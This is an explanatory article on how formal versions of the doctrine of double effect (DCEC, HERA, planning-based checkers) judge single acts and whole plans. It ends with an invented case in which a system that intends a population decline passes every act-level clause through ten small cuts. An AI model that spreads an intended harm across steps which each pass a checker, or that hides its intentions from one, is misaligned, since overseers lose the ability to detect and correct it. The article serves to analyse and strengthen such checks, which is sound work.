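# Whole plans or single acts: how formal versions of the doctrine of double effect judge intention

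## Double effect, plans and the example of a slowly shrinking district

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about actions that do both good and harm. Under this principle, a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a proportionate good even when the same harm would be impermissible as an end or a means. The doctrine developed in Catholic moral theology, and philosophers with many different views now apply it to air raids that kill civilians near a military target, surgery that ends a pregnancy, and drugs that might shorten a dying patient's life.

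Computer scientists have also written the doctrine into programs that evaluate what a machine does or is about to do. The programmer must decide whether the program evaluates one action, a whole plan, or the rule an agent follows in every situation. This decision hardly matters for someone who makes one choice at one moment, but it matters a good deal when harm builds up over years through steps that look harmless individually.

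### The four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Augustine had held that a person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who defends himself may intend to stay alive without intending the attacker's death. Aquinas added that the man acts unlawfully if he uses more violence than his defence needs.

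Later writers turned this into a list. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions, and an act must meet all of them at once:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good one.
4. The agent has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. It also requires the good effect to come from the act at least as directly as the bad one does, in the order of causes though not necessarily in the order of time. So a harm can come before the good without being a means to it, as long as the harm doesn't produce the good. Michael Walzer, writing on war, argued that agents who foresee a harm must also accept extra risk, or give up some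 of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

The traditional Catholic version of the doctrine absolutely forbids killing the innocent as a means to a good end. A secular version can be weaker, requiring only a stronger reason to justify a harm as a means than to justify the same harm as a side effect.

None of these versions excuses a harm merely because the agent did not intend it. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, made the same point with two examples. Merchants sell cooking oil that they know to be poisonous, and people die. Unemployed gravediggers hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but both groups are murderers, because earning a living does not justify killing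 anyone, whether or not the death is intended.

### The switch and the footbridge

Foot's paper also contains the example from which the best-known test cases developed. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) gave the choice to a passer-by and added a second story.

In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen, and the driver has fainted. A bystander can throw a switch and send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman. Most people think the bystander may do this, and the four conditions also permit it. Throwing a switch is morally indifferent, the bystander aims at saving five people, and saving five lives is a weighty reason for permitting one death. Thomson described a simple test for the remaining condition,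 which concerns means. If the one workman had vanished just before the bystander acted, the bystander would still have saved the five, so the workman's death is not a means of saving them.

In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a very fat man, whose body is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Shoving him off would kill him and save the five, so the number of deaths is the same as at the switch. Everybody Thomson had asked about this case thought the shove impermissible. The vanishing test gives the opposite result here, because without the man there is nothing to stop the trolley. On the usual reading, his death is therefore a means, which violates condition 3. It also violates condition 2, since a person who chooses a means intends it.

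The doctrine matches intuition less closely than the switch and footbridge cases suggest. Thomson also described a loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the body of the one heavy workman keeps the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the workman, as on the footbridge, but Thomson thought that the bystander may still turn the trolley. She looked to people's rights for the explanation instead. Foot had already given up the doctrine in favour of a distinction between the duty not to injure and the weaker duty to give aid. Elizabeth Anscombe, who upheld an absolute version of the doctrine, denied that it gives anyone permission to turn the trolley. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) does not try to settle these disputes. It takes the usual verdicts, that flipping the switch is allowed and pushing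 the man is forbidden, as results that its program should reproduce.

### Intended and foreseen

Most of the later discussion rests on Foot's definition of intention. In the strict sense, people intend their ends and the means to those ends, even means they regret. They merely foresee whatever else they expect to follow from what they do. Jeremy Bentham called these foreseen effects "obliquely" intended, which has confused readers because they are not intended in the strict sense. An end is what the agent ultimately aims at. A means is an effect through which the agent brings about its end, and the formal versions of the doctrine differ a good deal over how to turn "through which" into a test that a program can run.

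Foot's comparison of the tram driver with a judge helps to distinguish intended harm from foreseen harm. The judge can stop a riot and save five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. If the man on the track survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not then try to kill him, but if the judge's victim survives the hanging, the judge has to find another way to kill him. The intended harm is the one that the agent would still pursue if the first attempt failed. Foot did not think that this vindicated the doctrine, because it shows that an intended death is more certain, and she wanted to know whether intention matters when both deaths are equally certain.

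Intention is also separate from the distinction between acting and letting things happen. A person who wants someone dead, and so lets him die, intends the death as much as a poisoner does.

A harder problem, the problem of closeness, concerns harms that lie very near the means. Foot imagined cavers with a stick of dynamite, trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they intend only to blast him out of the hole and that his death is a side effect, but she admitted that defenders of the doctrine would have trouble explaining where to draw the line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. The footbridge case raises the same problem, since the man's weight stops the trolley, not his death. Anyone who writes the doctrine down for a machine has to settle the problem somehow,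 if only by deciding what to list as a single effect.

### Single acts and whole plans

Mangan's conditions are about "an action", but when Foot explained what is wrong with the judge's choice, she wrote of aiming at a death "as part of your plan". The doctrine therefore involves both the act, which the conditions test, and the plan, which gives the act its intention. In the switch case, the two coincide because the bystander's plan has only one step.

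Judging single acts and judging a whole plan can give different results when the plan has many steps. An act-level check tests whether one action at one time is permissible. A plan-level check applies the same test to a whole sequence of actions together with the goal it serves. The agent's policy is broader than either, since it is the rule for what the agent does in every situation it may meet, including situations that never arise. The judge's readiness to try again is part of such a policy. Each kind of check also needs a horizon, the last moment whose effects count.

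Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, gave a reason for judging whole plans rather than single acts. A utilitarian who judges every action by itself would have to forbid any step that lowers welfare for a while, even if the step is necessary for a much larger gain later. Judging the whole plan can allow the early loss for the sake of the later gain. In their example, judging acts one by one is too strict. It can just as easily be too lenient, when every step passes but their combined effect is terrible.

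Two formal tools recur in this literature. One is the event calculus, a logic of time; Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, describes it as a formalism for representing actions and their effects. It works with events and with fluents, which are conditions that can hold at one time and not at another, such as "this person is dead". The textbook section *Planning with Individuals and Relations* states the central rule in this form:

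$$holds(R,T) \leftarrow event(E,T_0) \wedge T_0<T \wedge initiates(E,R,T_0) \wedge \neg clipped(R,T_0,T)$$

In words, a condition, or "fluent", $R$ holds at time $T$ if some earlier event $E$ started it at $T_0$ and no event in between has ended it ("clipped" it). If a town closes its library in March, the fluent "the library is closed" holds in April without any further event, and in every later month until someone reopens the building. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) extends this calculus with operators for what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. Their conditions for double effect test a single action at the moment of acting.

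The other tool is the planning task, a description of a problem that a planning program can solve. It consists of variables, each with a short list of possible values; actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes; a starting state; and a goal. Lindner and colleagues add exogenous events, which are changes that happen at set times without any action by the agent. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the starting state and that ends with the goal achieved.

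Their switch case has variables for the lever, the position of the tram, the one man and the five men. The agent's only action is to pull the lever. The only event is the tram's advance, which happens twice: at time 1 the tram enters whichever track the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The five men's survival counts for 5 and their death for −5, the one man's for 1 and −1. The goal is that the five men are alive, and it includes nothing about the one man. In a planning task, the checker takes the agent's aim from the goal, whereas DCEC has formulas that record the agent's intentions directly. The footbridge task also rules out the cavers' excuse, because the push has a single effect, "dead on track", which doesn't separate the man's landing from his death.

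### The district case

Foot began her paper with the claim that most people think it right to raise a country's level of education, even if statistics predict that suicides will rise as a result. Public decisions often involve predicted harms of this kind, and they seldom consist of one act. The district case also involves such a harm, but it spreads the decision over ten years. The case was invented for this reference, with numbers chosen to keep the sums easy.

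A software system runs ten services for a district of 10,000 people, and every year it cuts one of them. Each cut saves 1 unit, and no resident notices any single cut. The population holds steady if the system cuts five services or fewer, but halves to 5,000 over twenty years if it cuts six or more. The example counts that decline as a harm but doesn't specify whether people move away, die sooner or have fewer children.

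The harm has a value in the same units as the savings, at first −4 and later −20. All ten cuts together save 10 units, so the whole programme has a net value of 6 if the harm is −4 and −10 if it is −20. Stopping after five cuts would save 5 units and leave the population unchanged.

The system can have any of three motives. It may want a balanced budget and get it from the savings, in which case the decline is a foreseen side effect that it does not need. It may want a balanced budget and rely on the decline to achieve it, because 5,000 people cost less to look after than 10,000; then the decline is its means. Or it may want a smaller population for its own sake, with the savings as a by-product, and then the decline is its end. The sums and the ten cuts are the same in all three cases. The difference would show if people stayed and the population did not fall. A system that wanted only the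 savings would have no reason to act, while one that needed or wanted the decline would have to look for another way to bring it about, like Foot's judge.

The harm, too, can arise in three ways:

- In the threshold version the sixth cut starts the decline. The five cuts before it do nothing to the population, and the four after it come when the decline has already begun.
- In the delayed version no cut starts the decline. Once six services are gone, a later natural process sets it off, for instance a hard winter after which families stop moving in. In a planning task this would be an exogenous event.
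- In the gradual version there is no threshold, and the harm comes in ten equal parts. Each cut costs the district 500 people over twenty years, or about 25 a year out of 10,000, which is too few for anyone to notice. One cut's share of the harm is −0.4 if the whole decline counts as −4, and −2 if it counts as −20.

The story has eighteen versions, which combine three motives, three ways for the harm to arise and two values for the harm. In every version, the record of the system's actions lists the same ten cuts, one a year, each with a saving of 1 unit. Which versions fail which checks?

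## Checking one action at a time

An agent can only choose what it does now. In the district case, the system decides this year whether to close one service, and next year it can decide again with new figures and perhaps new aims. An act-level check tests the decision the agent faces now. Ethical principles have also traditionally judged the execution of one action, as Lindner notes in *Felix Lindner Publications* when he introduces his work on plans.

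Such a check also takes little computation. If ten actions are available each year, a ten-year programme can run in ten billion ways, but this year's decision has only ten options. An agent that runs the check before every action will never perform one that fails it, so nobody has to predict everything it might do later.

The verdict also comes with a reason, because a failed condition identifies what is wrong with the action. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a robot that can tell a person that a lie is wrong because it would use a bad means. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, think that any program reasoning about ethically charged situations should be able to explain itself in this way. They also hold the act-level view that what matters is what the agent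 intends and believes at the time of the action, rather than at other times.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

In the DCEC of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, $\mathbf{K}(a,t,\phi)$ means that agent $a$ knows at time $t$ that $\phi$ is true, and $\mathbf{B}$, $\mathbf{D}$ and $\mathbf{I}$ work the same way for belief, desire and intention. The obligation operator takes two formulae, and $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\phi,\chi)$ means that if $\phi$ holds, $a$ ought at $t$ to bring about $\chi$. Each attitude is held at a specific time, so an agent can intend something in March and no longer intend it in April.

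Ordinary first-order logic handles attitudes such as knowledge and intention badly. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. First-order logic lets a prover replace any name with another name for the same thing, so it could swap "the owner of the knife" for "Moe" and conclude that the detective does know Moe is the killer, which contradicts what we supposed. The same swap would make the doctrine of double effect unworkable. A nurse who intends to open the door at the end of the corridor doesn't intend to open the door that wakes the ward, even if she knows it's the same door.

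Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore use their own theorem prover, ShadowProver. It replaces each statement about an attitude with a single opaque symbol before passing the problem to an ordinary first-order prover, which then cannot make swaps inside the statement. ShadowProver then applies the rules for attitudes and alternates between the two kinds of reasoning.

### The clauses of the check

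The check is a predicate with six arguments, $\mathcal{DDE}(\Gamma,\sigma,a,\alpha,t,H)$. $\Gamma$ is the set of background axioms, such as the physics of trolleys and what the agent knows. $\sigma$ describes the situation, $a$ is the agent, $\alpha$ is the type of action, $t$ is when it occurs, and $H$ is the horizon. The action starts one set of fluents, $\alpha_I^{a,t}$, and ends another, $\alpha_T^{a,t}$. It complies with the doctrine if it satisfies clauses F1 to F4.

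F1 requires that the action is not forbidden. An action is forbidden if the agent ought not to do it, and the paper prints the clause like this, where $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\not\vdash$ means "does not prove":

$$\Gamma \not\vdash \neg\mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\neg happens(action(a,\alpha),t))$$

Read literally, this clause is backwards. If the axioms are consistent, an action they forbid passes, because nobody can prove that it isn't prohibited, and an action they explicitly clear fails. Removing the inner negation would give a lenient clause, which an action passes unless the axioms prove that it is prohibited. Changing $\not\vdash$ to $\vdash$ would give a strict clause, which an action passes only if the axioms prove that it isn't prohibited. The two versions differ when the axioms prove neither. For example, closing a library that no rule mentions would pass the lenient clause and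 fail the strict one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably meant the strict one, since they later list provable statements of the form $\neg\mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\neg\phi)$ among the things a checker needs.

F2 requires the action to do enough good on balance. A utility function $\mu$ assigns a number to every fluent at every moment, with positive numbers for good effects and negative ones for bad effects. Let $S(y)$ be the combined utility, at moment $y$, of all the fluents that the action started, and let $E(y)$ be the combined utility of all those that it ended. The difference between the two, summed over every moment after the action up to the horizon, must exceed a positive threshold, $\gamma$:

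$$\Gamma\vdash\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\big(S(y)-E(y)\big)>\gamma$$

Because the clause subtracts $E(y)$, ending something bad counts as a gain. The sum includes a fluent's value at moment $y$ whether or not the fluent still holds then. If a town closes its library in March and reopens it in June, the sum still counts the closure until December, unless $\mu$ already accounts for the reopening. The threshold is a fixed margin, whereas the traditional doctrine requires a reason proportionate to the harm. With a threshold of 0.5 and one unit per life, killing a hundred people to save a hundred and one passes F2 by the same margin as killing one to save two.

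Intention comes in with F3, which has two parts. In F3a, the agent must intend at least one good effect, either by starting something good or by ending something bad:

$$\Gamma\vdash \exists f_g\in\alpha_I^{a,t}\ \mathbf{I}(a,t,Holds(f_g,y))\ \lor\ \exists f_b\in\alpha_T^{a,t}\ \mathbf{I}(a,t,\neg Holds(f_b,y))$$

Here $f_g$ is a good fluent, $f_b$ is a bad one, and $y$ is some moment after $t$ and no later than $H$. A comment in the paper adds that F2 should still hold if every other good effect is removed. This requirement is important, although the formula leaves it out. A bystander might turn the trolley only to save a hat on the main track, while foreseeing that five people will also live. He satisfies the formula because saving the hat is an intended good effect, but the hat alone can't outweigh the death on the side track.

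F3b requires that the agent intends no bad effect. For every bad fluent that the action starts, every good fluent that it ends, and every moment up to the horizon:

$$\Gamma\not\vdash \mathbf{I}(a,t,Holds(f_b,y))\quad\text{and}\quad\Gamma\not\vdash \mathbf{I}(a,t,\neg Holds(f_g,y))$$

So the test requires proof of a good intention, but only the absence of proof of a bad one. If the axioms contain too little about what a system wants, the system passes F3b by default. F3b also covers only harms that start or end with this action, so it can miss harm that builds up over several actions.

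F4 requires that no harm is a means to a good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write $\rhd$ for "is a means to" and give one of four parallel versions, which differ in whether each effect consists in a fluent holding or not holding:

$$\Gamma\vdash\neg\rhd\big(Holds(f_b,t_1),Holds(f_g,t_2)\big)$$

F4 applies to any bad fluent and any good fluent that hold after $t$ and up to $H$. As printed, it isn't limited to harms that the action itself starts, so it is broader than F3b. Under F4, no amount of good makes up for a harm that serves as a means.

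In the informal version, an agent whose action has bad effects must also wish that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. This condition, F5, would distinguish a reluctant agent from an eager one, but checking it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in hypothetical situations. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered that too hard to compute for the time being, so they gave no formula for F5.

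### When one effect is a means to another

The event calculus has no notion of a means, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define one. They remove the things involved in the first effect and check whether the second effect still occurs. If it doesn't, the first effect was a means to the second; otherwise, it was a side effect. For example, when a stone breaks a window, the window would have stayed whole without the stone.

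The formal definition has three steps. First, $\odot(f)$ collects the names in a fluent, so that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord get $\{jack\}$ from "Jack is hungry" and $\{jack, sister(mary), mary\}$ from "Jack is married to Mary's sister". Next, $\otimes(\Gamma,\theta)$ is the set of axioms that mention nothing in the set $\theta$. Finally, a fluent $f$ at time $t_1$ is a means to a fluent $g$ at a later time $t_2$ if, supposing that both hold,

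$$\Gamma-\otimes(\Gamma,\odot(f))\vdash\neg Holds(g,t_2)$$

This last formula conflicts with the explanation around it. The set $\otimes(\Gamma,\odot(f))$ already consists of the axioms without the entities in $f$. Subtracting it from $\Gamma$ leaves only the axioms that do mention those entities, which is the opposite of removing them. To match the explanation, the formula should read

$$\otimes(\Gamma,\odot(f))\vdash\neg Holds(g,t_2)$$

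The footbridge case shows that the formula was misprinted. With the corrected formula, the prover drops every axiom about the man on the bridge and derives that the trolley kills the people on the track, so the man's death counts as a means to saving them. With the printed formula, the prover keeps only the axioms about the man. It can't derive anyone else's death without axioms about the trolley or the people on the track, so the push passes F4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the push fails F4, so their program presumably follows their explanation.

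The corrected definition resembles Thomson's vanishing test, and it solves the problem of closeness. Nobody can claim that the man's weight was the means and his death a side effect, because the definition removes the whole man.

The test works less well when the good and the bad effect involve the same thing. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example of hitting a window with a bat, the fluent contains both the window and the bat, and once both are removed there is nothing left to break. They accept that this is counterintuitive, but the consequences can be worse in other cases. If a drug cures a patient and makes her hair fall out, removing the patient also removes the cure, so her baldness counts as a means to her recovery and F4 forbids the treatment. The verdict can therefore depend on which things the programmer names separately. A programmer who writes both the savings and the decline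 in the district case as facts about "the district" would get the same result even for a system that doesn't use the decline to produce the savings.

### The switch and the footbridge as programs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the clauses on the switch and footbridge cases, with two people in danger instead of five. The trolley starts at position 0 on the main track and moves one position per time step. The two people, $P_1$ and $P_2$, are at positions 4 and 5. In the switch case, a third person, $P_3$, is on the side track, and in the footbridge case the agent can push $P_3$ onto position 3 of the main track. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.5.

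The agent's intention comes from a rule of DCEC. The axioms state that the agent ought to save $P_1$ and $P_2$. If the agent knows it is in the trolley situation and believes it has this obligation, the rule yields the intention that neither of them die. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive the obligation from something more basic, but they note that experimenters also tell human subjects outright to save the people.

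The switch case took 39 formulae and the footbridge case 38. These are the run times:

| Step | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds in total for the two cases. Throwing the switch satisfied every clause, while pushing the man failed only F4.

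The push passes F3b because DCEC has no rule that turns a means into an intention, whereas Foot's definition counts a chosen means as intended. The axioms yield an intention to save two people but no intention concerning $P_3$, so only F4 forbids the push.

No fluent has positive utility here, so an action can do good only by ending something bad. But $P_1$ and $P_2$ are still alive when the agent acts, and in the event calculus an action can't end a death that hasn't happened. F2 and F3a can therefore hold only if preventing a death counts as terminating a fluent. On this generous reading, each moment contributes −1 for $P_3$ and +2 for $P_1$ and $P_2$ together, a net gain of 1, which is above the threshold.

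With the same numbers, whether the push passes F2 can depend on the horizon. Suppose each death counts only from the moment when it happens, or would have happened. The push kills $P_3$ at time 3 and prevents deaths at times 4 and 5. The running total is −1 at times 3 and 4, 0 at time 5 and 1 at time 6, so the push fails F2 with any horizon up to 5 and passes with a horizon of 6. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger. That is true of F3b and F4, which must hold at every moment up to $H$, but a longer horizon can help an action pass F2. They also allow an infinite horizon, although a death that counts −1 at every moment would then have an infinite disutility.

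The two cases, each with about forty handwritten formulae, show that the clauses can reproduce verdicts their designers had chosen in advance. They show little about how much computation a realistic case would need. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that no procedure can decide every question in first-order logic. This is especially awkward for F3b, because a prover that finds no proof of a bad intention may have stopped too early.

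### Access to the system's intentions

F3 can't be applied unless the checker knows what the system intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate this with two self-driving cars that have the same utilities and the same options. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Each car must hit either a person or a dog. The ordinary car complies with the doctrine if it hits the dog, but the dog-killer violates it by doing the same, although an onlooker would see no difference. Hitting the person would presumably fail F2, so the dog-killer would have no permissible option, even though its owner would still want it to hit the dog.

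Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a checker can't work out intentions from utilities alone, because people don't intend everything they value. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people don't intend to win it, since they know they almost certainly won't. In their view, an intention depends at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, and how the two combine is an open question.

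This rules out checking a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are all one can observe. Asking such a system what it intends would make the check depend on an honest answer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's minimum, which they call the gray-box requirement, is that the checker must be able to establish at any time what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do.

A planning program meets the first half of this requirement easily, because its goal can serve as its intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch how the check might work for a planner in the style of STRIPS, a classic planning system where an action changes the world by adding some facts and deleting others. They define a means differently for this kind of planner. An effect $e_1$ is a means to $e_2$ if $e_1$ is a precondition of some action $a_1$ in the plan and a later action $a_2$ adds $e_2$. So even in this act-level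 paper, deciding whether something is a means can involve several actions.

The sketch needs more work, and its authors call it preliminary. The definition depends only on the order of the two actions and requires no causal link between them. If a household robot sweeps up a broken vase and then makes tea, the broken vase counts as a means to the tea. The definition can also miss real means. In a plan to poison an uncle and then claim his life insurance, the uncle's death is a precondition of the claim, and the claim itself adds the money. Because no later action adds the money, the definition doesn't count the death as a means to it.

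The doctrine is harder to apply to systems that maximise a reward without an explicit goal. For these, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest breaking each state into separate variables, so that good and bad effects can be identified, and adding goal states by hand to supply the intention.

### Stronger, weaker and later versions

The 2017 paper also describes variants of the check. One of them applies it to every action at every moment, for an agent in a given situation:

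$$\forall \alpha,t.\ \mathcal{DDE}(\Gamma,\sigma,a,\alpha,t,H)$$

This repeats the single-action test and never adds up the effects of different actions, so it doesn't test the agent's conduct as a whole. A further variant would also cover every situation, which would bring it close to a test of the agent's policy. The paper's version of DCEC can't express that variant, because it would have to quantify over formulae.

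Another variant, Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, is meant for actions that most people accept even though they use a harm as a means, such as turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case. It allows these actions as long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their clauses include this doctrine, and the natural way to get it is to drop F4 and keep F3b. But F4 was the only clause that the push violated in their footbridge simulation. Without F4, the push would be permissible too, so triple effect needs a better account of which harms an agent intends than the simulation provides.

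The 2017 clauses could not handle uncertainty, and *Strength Factors* (2017) proposed a system of uncertainty for this kind of logic. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues restated the informal conditions in terms of the agent's beliefs, so that the agent must believe that the action is not forbidden and that its net utility exceeds $\gamma$. This makes the check fairer to an agent who acts on wrong information, but it also helps an agent who has never looked into the consequences.

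The same paper describes an exception for self-sacrifice. Under the original conditions, a man who jumps from the footbridge to stop the trolley uses his own death as a means, which is just as forbidden as using someone else's. The revised condition permits a harmful means if the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself. The agent must know that it is the one being harmed. A robot might know that unit 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is unit 7. The paper gives a proof procedure for a simplified logic that can't yet represent such self-knowledge. The exception applies only to the condition on means, so the man who jumps is still forbidden to intend his own death.

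In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) apply the check to human beings. They imagine an AI that locks guns when firing them would be wrong. In one simulation, the program proves in under a second that it must lock an attacker's gun. In the other, it takes three seconds to prove that it must not lock the guns of the police, who kill the attacker to save four officers. They use the 2017 conditions, and the counterfactual one still has no formula. The program must now determine a person's intentions, which is much harder than reading a planner's goal.

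The corrected definition of a means would let the police shoot. Removing the attacker from the axioms leaves the four officers safe, so his death is not a means to their safety. Many people would agree with this result but find the explanation strange, since killing him is how the police stop him.

### HERA's causal models

HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library that applies several ethical principles, including double effect, to the same situation. It represents the situation as a causal agency model, a tuple $(A,C,F,I,u,W)$. $A$ contains the possible actions and $C$ the possible consequences, all of which are true or false. $F$ contains equations for how each consequence depends on the actions and on other consequences, with no circular dependencies. $u$ assigns utilities, and $W$ contains the options, in each of which exactly one action is true.

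$I$ contains one set of intentions for each action, and a person writes these sets. For the switch case, Lindner and colleagues record that someone who throws the switch intends to throw it and intends that the five not die. They don't list the one man's death, so HERA treats it as unintended.

HERA defines causes by a "but-for" test. One thing causes another if both are true and the second would have been false had the first been false. To apply the test, HERA sets the first variable to false, ignores the equation that would normally determine it, and recalculates the rest. An action is then permissible under five conditions:

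1. The action itself has a utility of at least 0.
2. No intended consequence has negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has positive utility.
4. No consequence with negative utility causes one with positive utility.
5. The consequences that the action causes have a positive total utility.

Throwing the switch passes, with a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4. Lindner and colleagues also consider a care robot that tells an old man, Mr. Smith, that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthy. The false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5. The robot's listed intention includes the lie and his health but not the false belief, so the conditions on intention hold. The lie fails because the false belief causes his good health. As in DCEC's footbridge simulation, the condition on means rules out an act that the conditions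 on intention allow.

The third case is an overloaded boat that will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throw the heaviest person into the sea. HERA permits this because the heaviest person would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. The principle doesn't apply to doing nothing, because in these models refraining from action has no direct consequences. It also wouldn't apply to a system that let a service collapse instead of closing it.

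HERA can also represent uncertainty about what is good. In one example, a robot starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination of cakes and deaths being good or bad. After it observes praise for a cake and punishment for a death, its degree of belief that double effect permits killing three people falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

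In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) applied the same principle in Juno, their group's reimplementation of HERA. They modelled a smart home that should turn on the lights during a fire at night so that people can see their way out. The lights have a utility of −1 because they use electricity, and people's safety has a utility of +10. The program ruled out evacuating the house because the lights were a negative consequence that caused a positive one. The condition on means forbids using any harm to bring about a good, however small the harm, and the programmers had counted a small electricity bill as a harm.

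The researchers who built Juno couldn't agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards listing the electricity as a separate effect of the lights being on. Although this would change only the diagram and not the house, the lights would then have no negative utility of their own, and the negative utility of the electricity would no longer lie on the path to safety. The change would also remove a second problem, because the model lists the lights being on as an intended consequence, which may not have negative utility.

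The example also fits poorly with the rule of one action per option. People get out only if the house both turns on the lights and attempts an evacuation. These are two actions, but Dennis and Fisher list "doing both" among the options after stating the rule. To follow the rule, a programmer would have to define the pair as a single action with its own set of intentions.

### Logic programs and counterfactuals

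Two other groups had already written the doctrine as logic programs, which derive conclusions from facts and if-then rules. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia published theirs in 2015 and extended the approach in 2017. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya published another in 2016. The field is still small. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, a review of 60 papers, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) list just three applied versions of double effect: the 2017 work of Berreby's group, DCEC, and the planning version of Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel.

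Both logic programs evaluate an action by the effects that follow from it in a given scenario, but they differ in how they identify a means. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Berreby's group deliberately avoids counterfactuals, which leaves it with causal rules about what actually happens. Pereira and Saptawijaya use counterfactuals and count a harm as a means if the good would not have come about without it.

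Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that neither program can represent intention properly, because both use a logic that lets "Moe" replace "the owner of the knife" when both refer to the same person. The programmer then has to state an agent's intentions as ordinary facts, or the program has to derive them from the causal structure of the scenario. The objection is fair for a detective with incomplete knowledge, but weaker in a trolley case, where a programmer has listed a handful of effects and each has only one name.

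The result of a counterfactual test can depend on what it supposes away. On the footbridge, the five people die if we suppose that the man isn't there, but they live if we suppose that he is there and survives the collision, because his body still stops the trolley. DCEC removes the man, so his death counts as a means. HERA changes one variable at a time. If a programmer uses one variable for "the man's body blocks the track" and another for "the man dies", setting the death to false leaves the track blocked and the five people alive. His death is then not a means, all five conditions hold, and HERA permits the push. HERA forbids the push only if the programmer combines the blocking and the dying into one variable.

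## How an intended decline can pass every step

A system that wants the district to shrink can make all ten cuts without failing any clause of the DCEC check. This is possible because F3b, the clause against intending a bad effect, covers only the bad fluents that an action starts and the good ones it ends. If something else starts the decline, every cut passes F3b, even when one can prove from the axioms that the system intends the decline. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't discuss this kind of programme, so the derivation below is this reference's own.

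### Filling in the numbers

Applying the clauses to the district case requires a few more details. The system closes one service a year in years 1 to 10, and the axioms prove that no cut is prohibited, so every cut passes F1. The threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5, as in the trolley simulations. Each saving of 1 counts once, in the year after the cut. Let $d$ be the fluent "the district is in decline". Its value is −4 or −20 in the year when the population reaches 5,000 and 0 in every other year.

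A system that wants only the decline, and gets the savings as a by-product, intends no good effect, so all its cuts fail F3a. This changes if the district council orders the system to save money and the system believes that the order binds it. The system then intends each saving, whatever else it wants, by the same rule that turned an obligation into an intention in the trolley simulations. From here on, all three systems are under such an order.

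The informal version of the same condition is stricter than the formula. It requires the agent to intend "only the good effects", and a system that also intends a decline arguably fails that requirement. F3a omits the word "only", so F3b has to cover bad intentions.

### When the sixth cut starts the decline

In the threshold version, the sixth cut starts $d$ in year 6, and the population reaches 5,000 in year 26. The other nine cuts start nothing bad, so they pass F3b whatever the system intends. The sixth cut fails if the horizon extends to year 26 and the axioms prove that the system intends the decline. With a horizon of year 25, $d$ has no negative value at any moment the check covers, so it doesn't count as a bad effect and the sixth cut passes too.

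With the longer horizon, the sixth cut also fails F2, the clause on net utility, whatever the system's motive. The cut saves 1 and starts a harm of 4 or 20, for a net utility of −3 or −19. Even a system that wants only the savings therefore has to stop after five cuts. If the harm is 4, stopping there leaves the district 1 unit worse off than making all ten cuts would.

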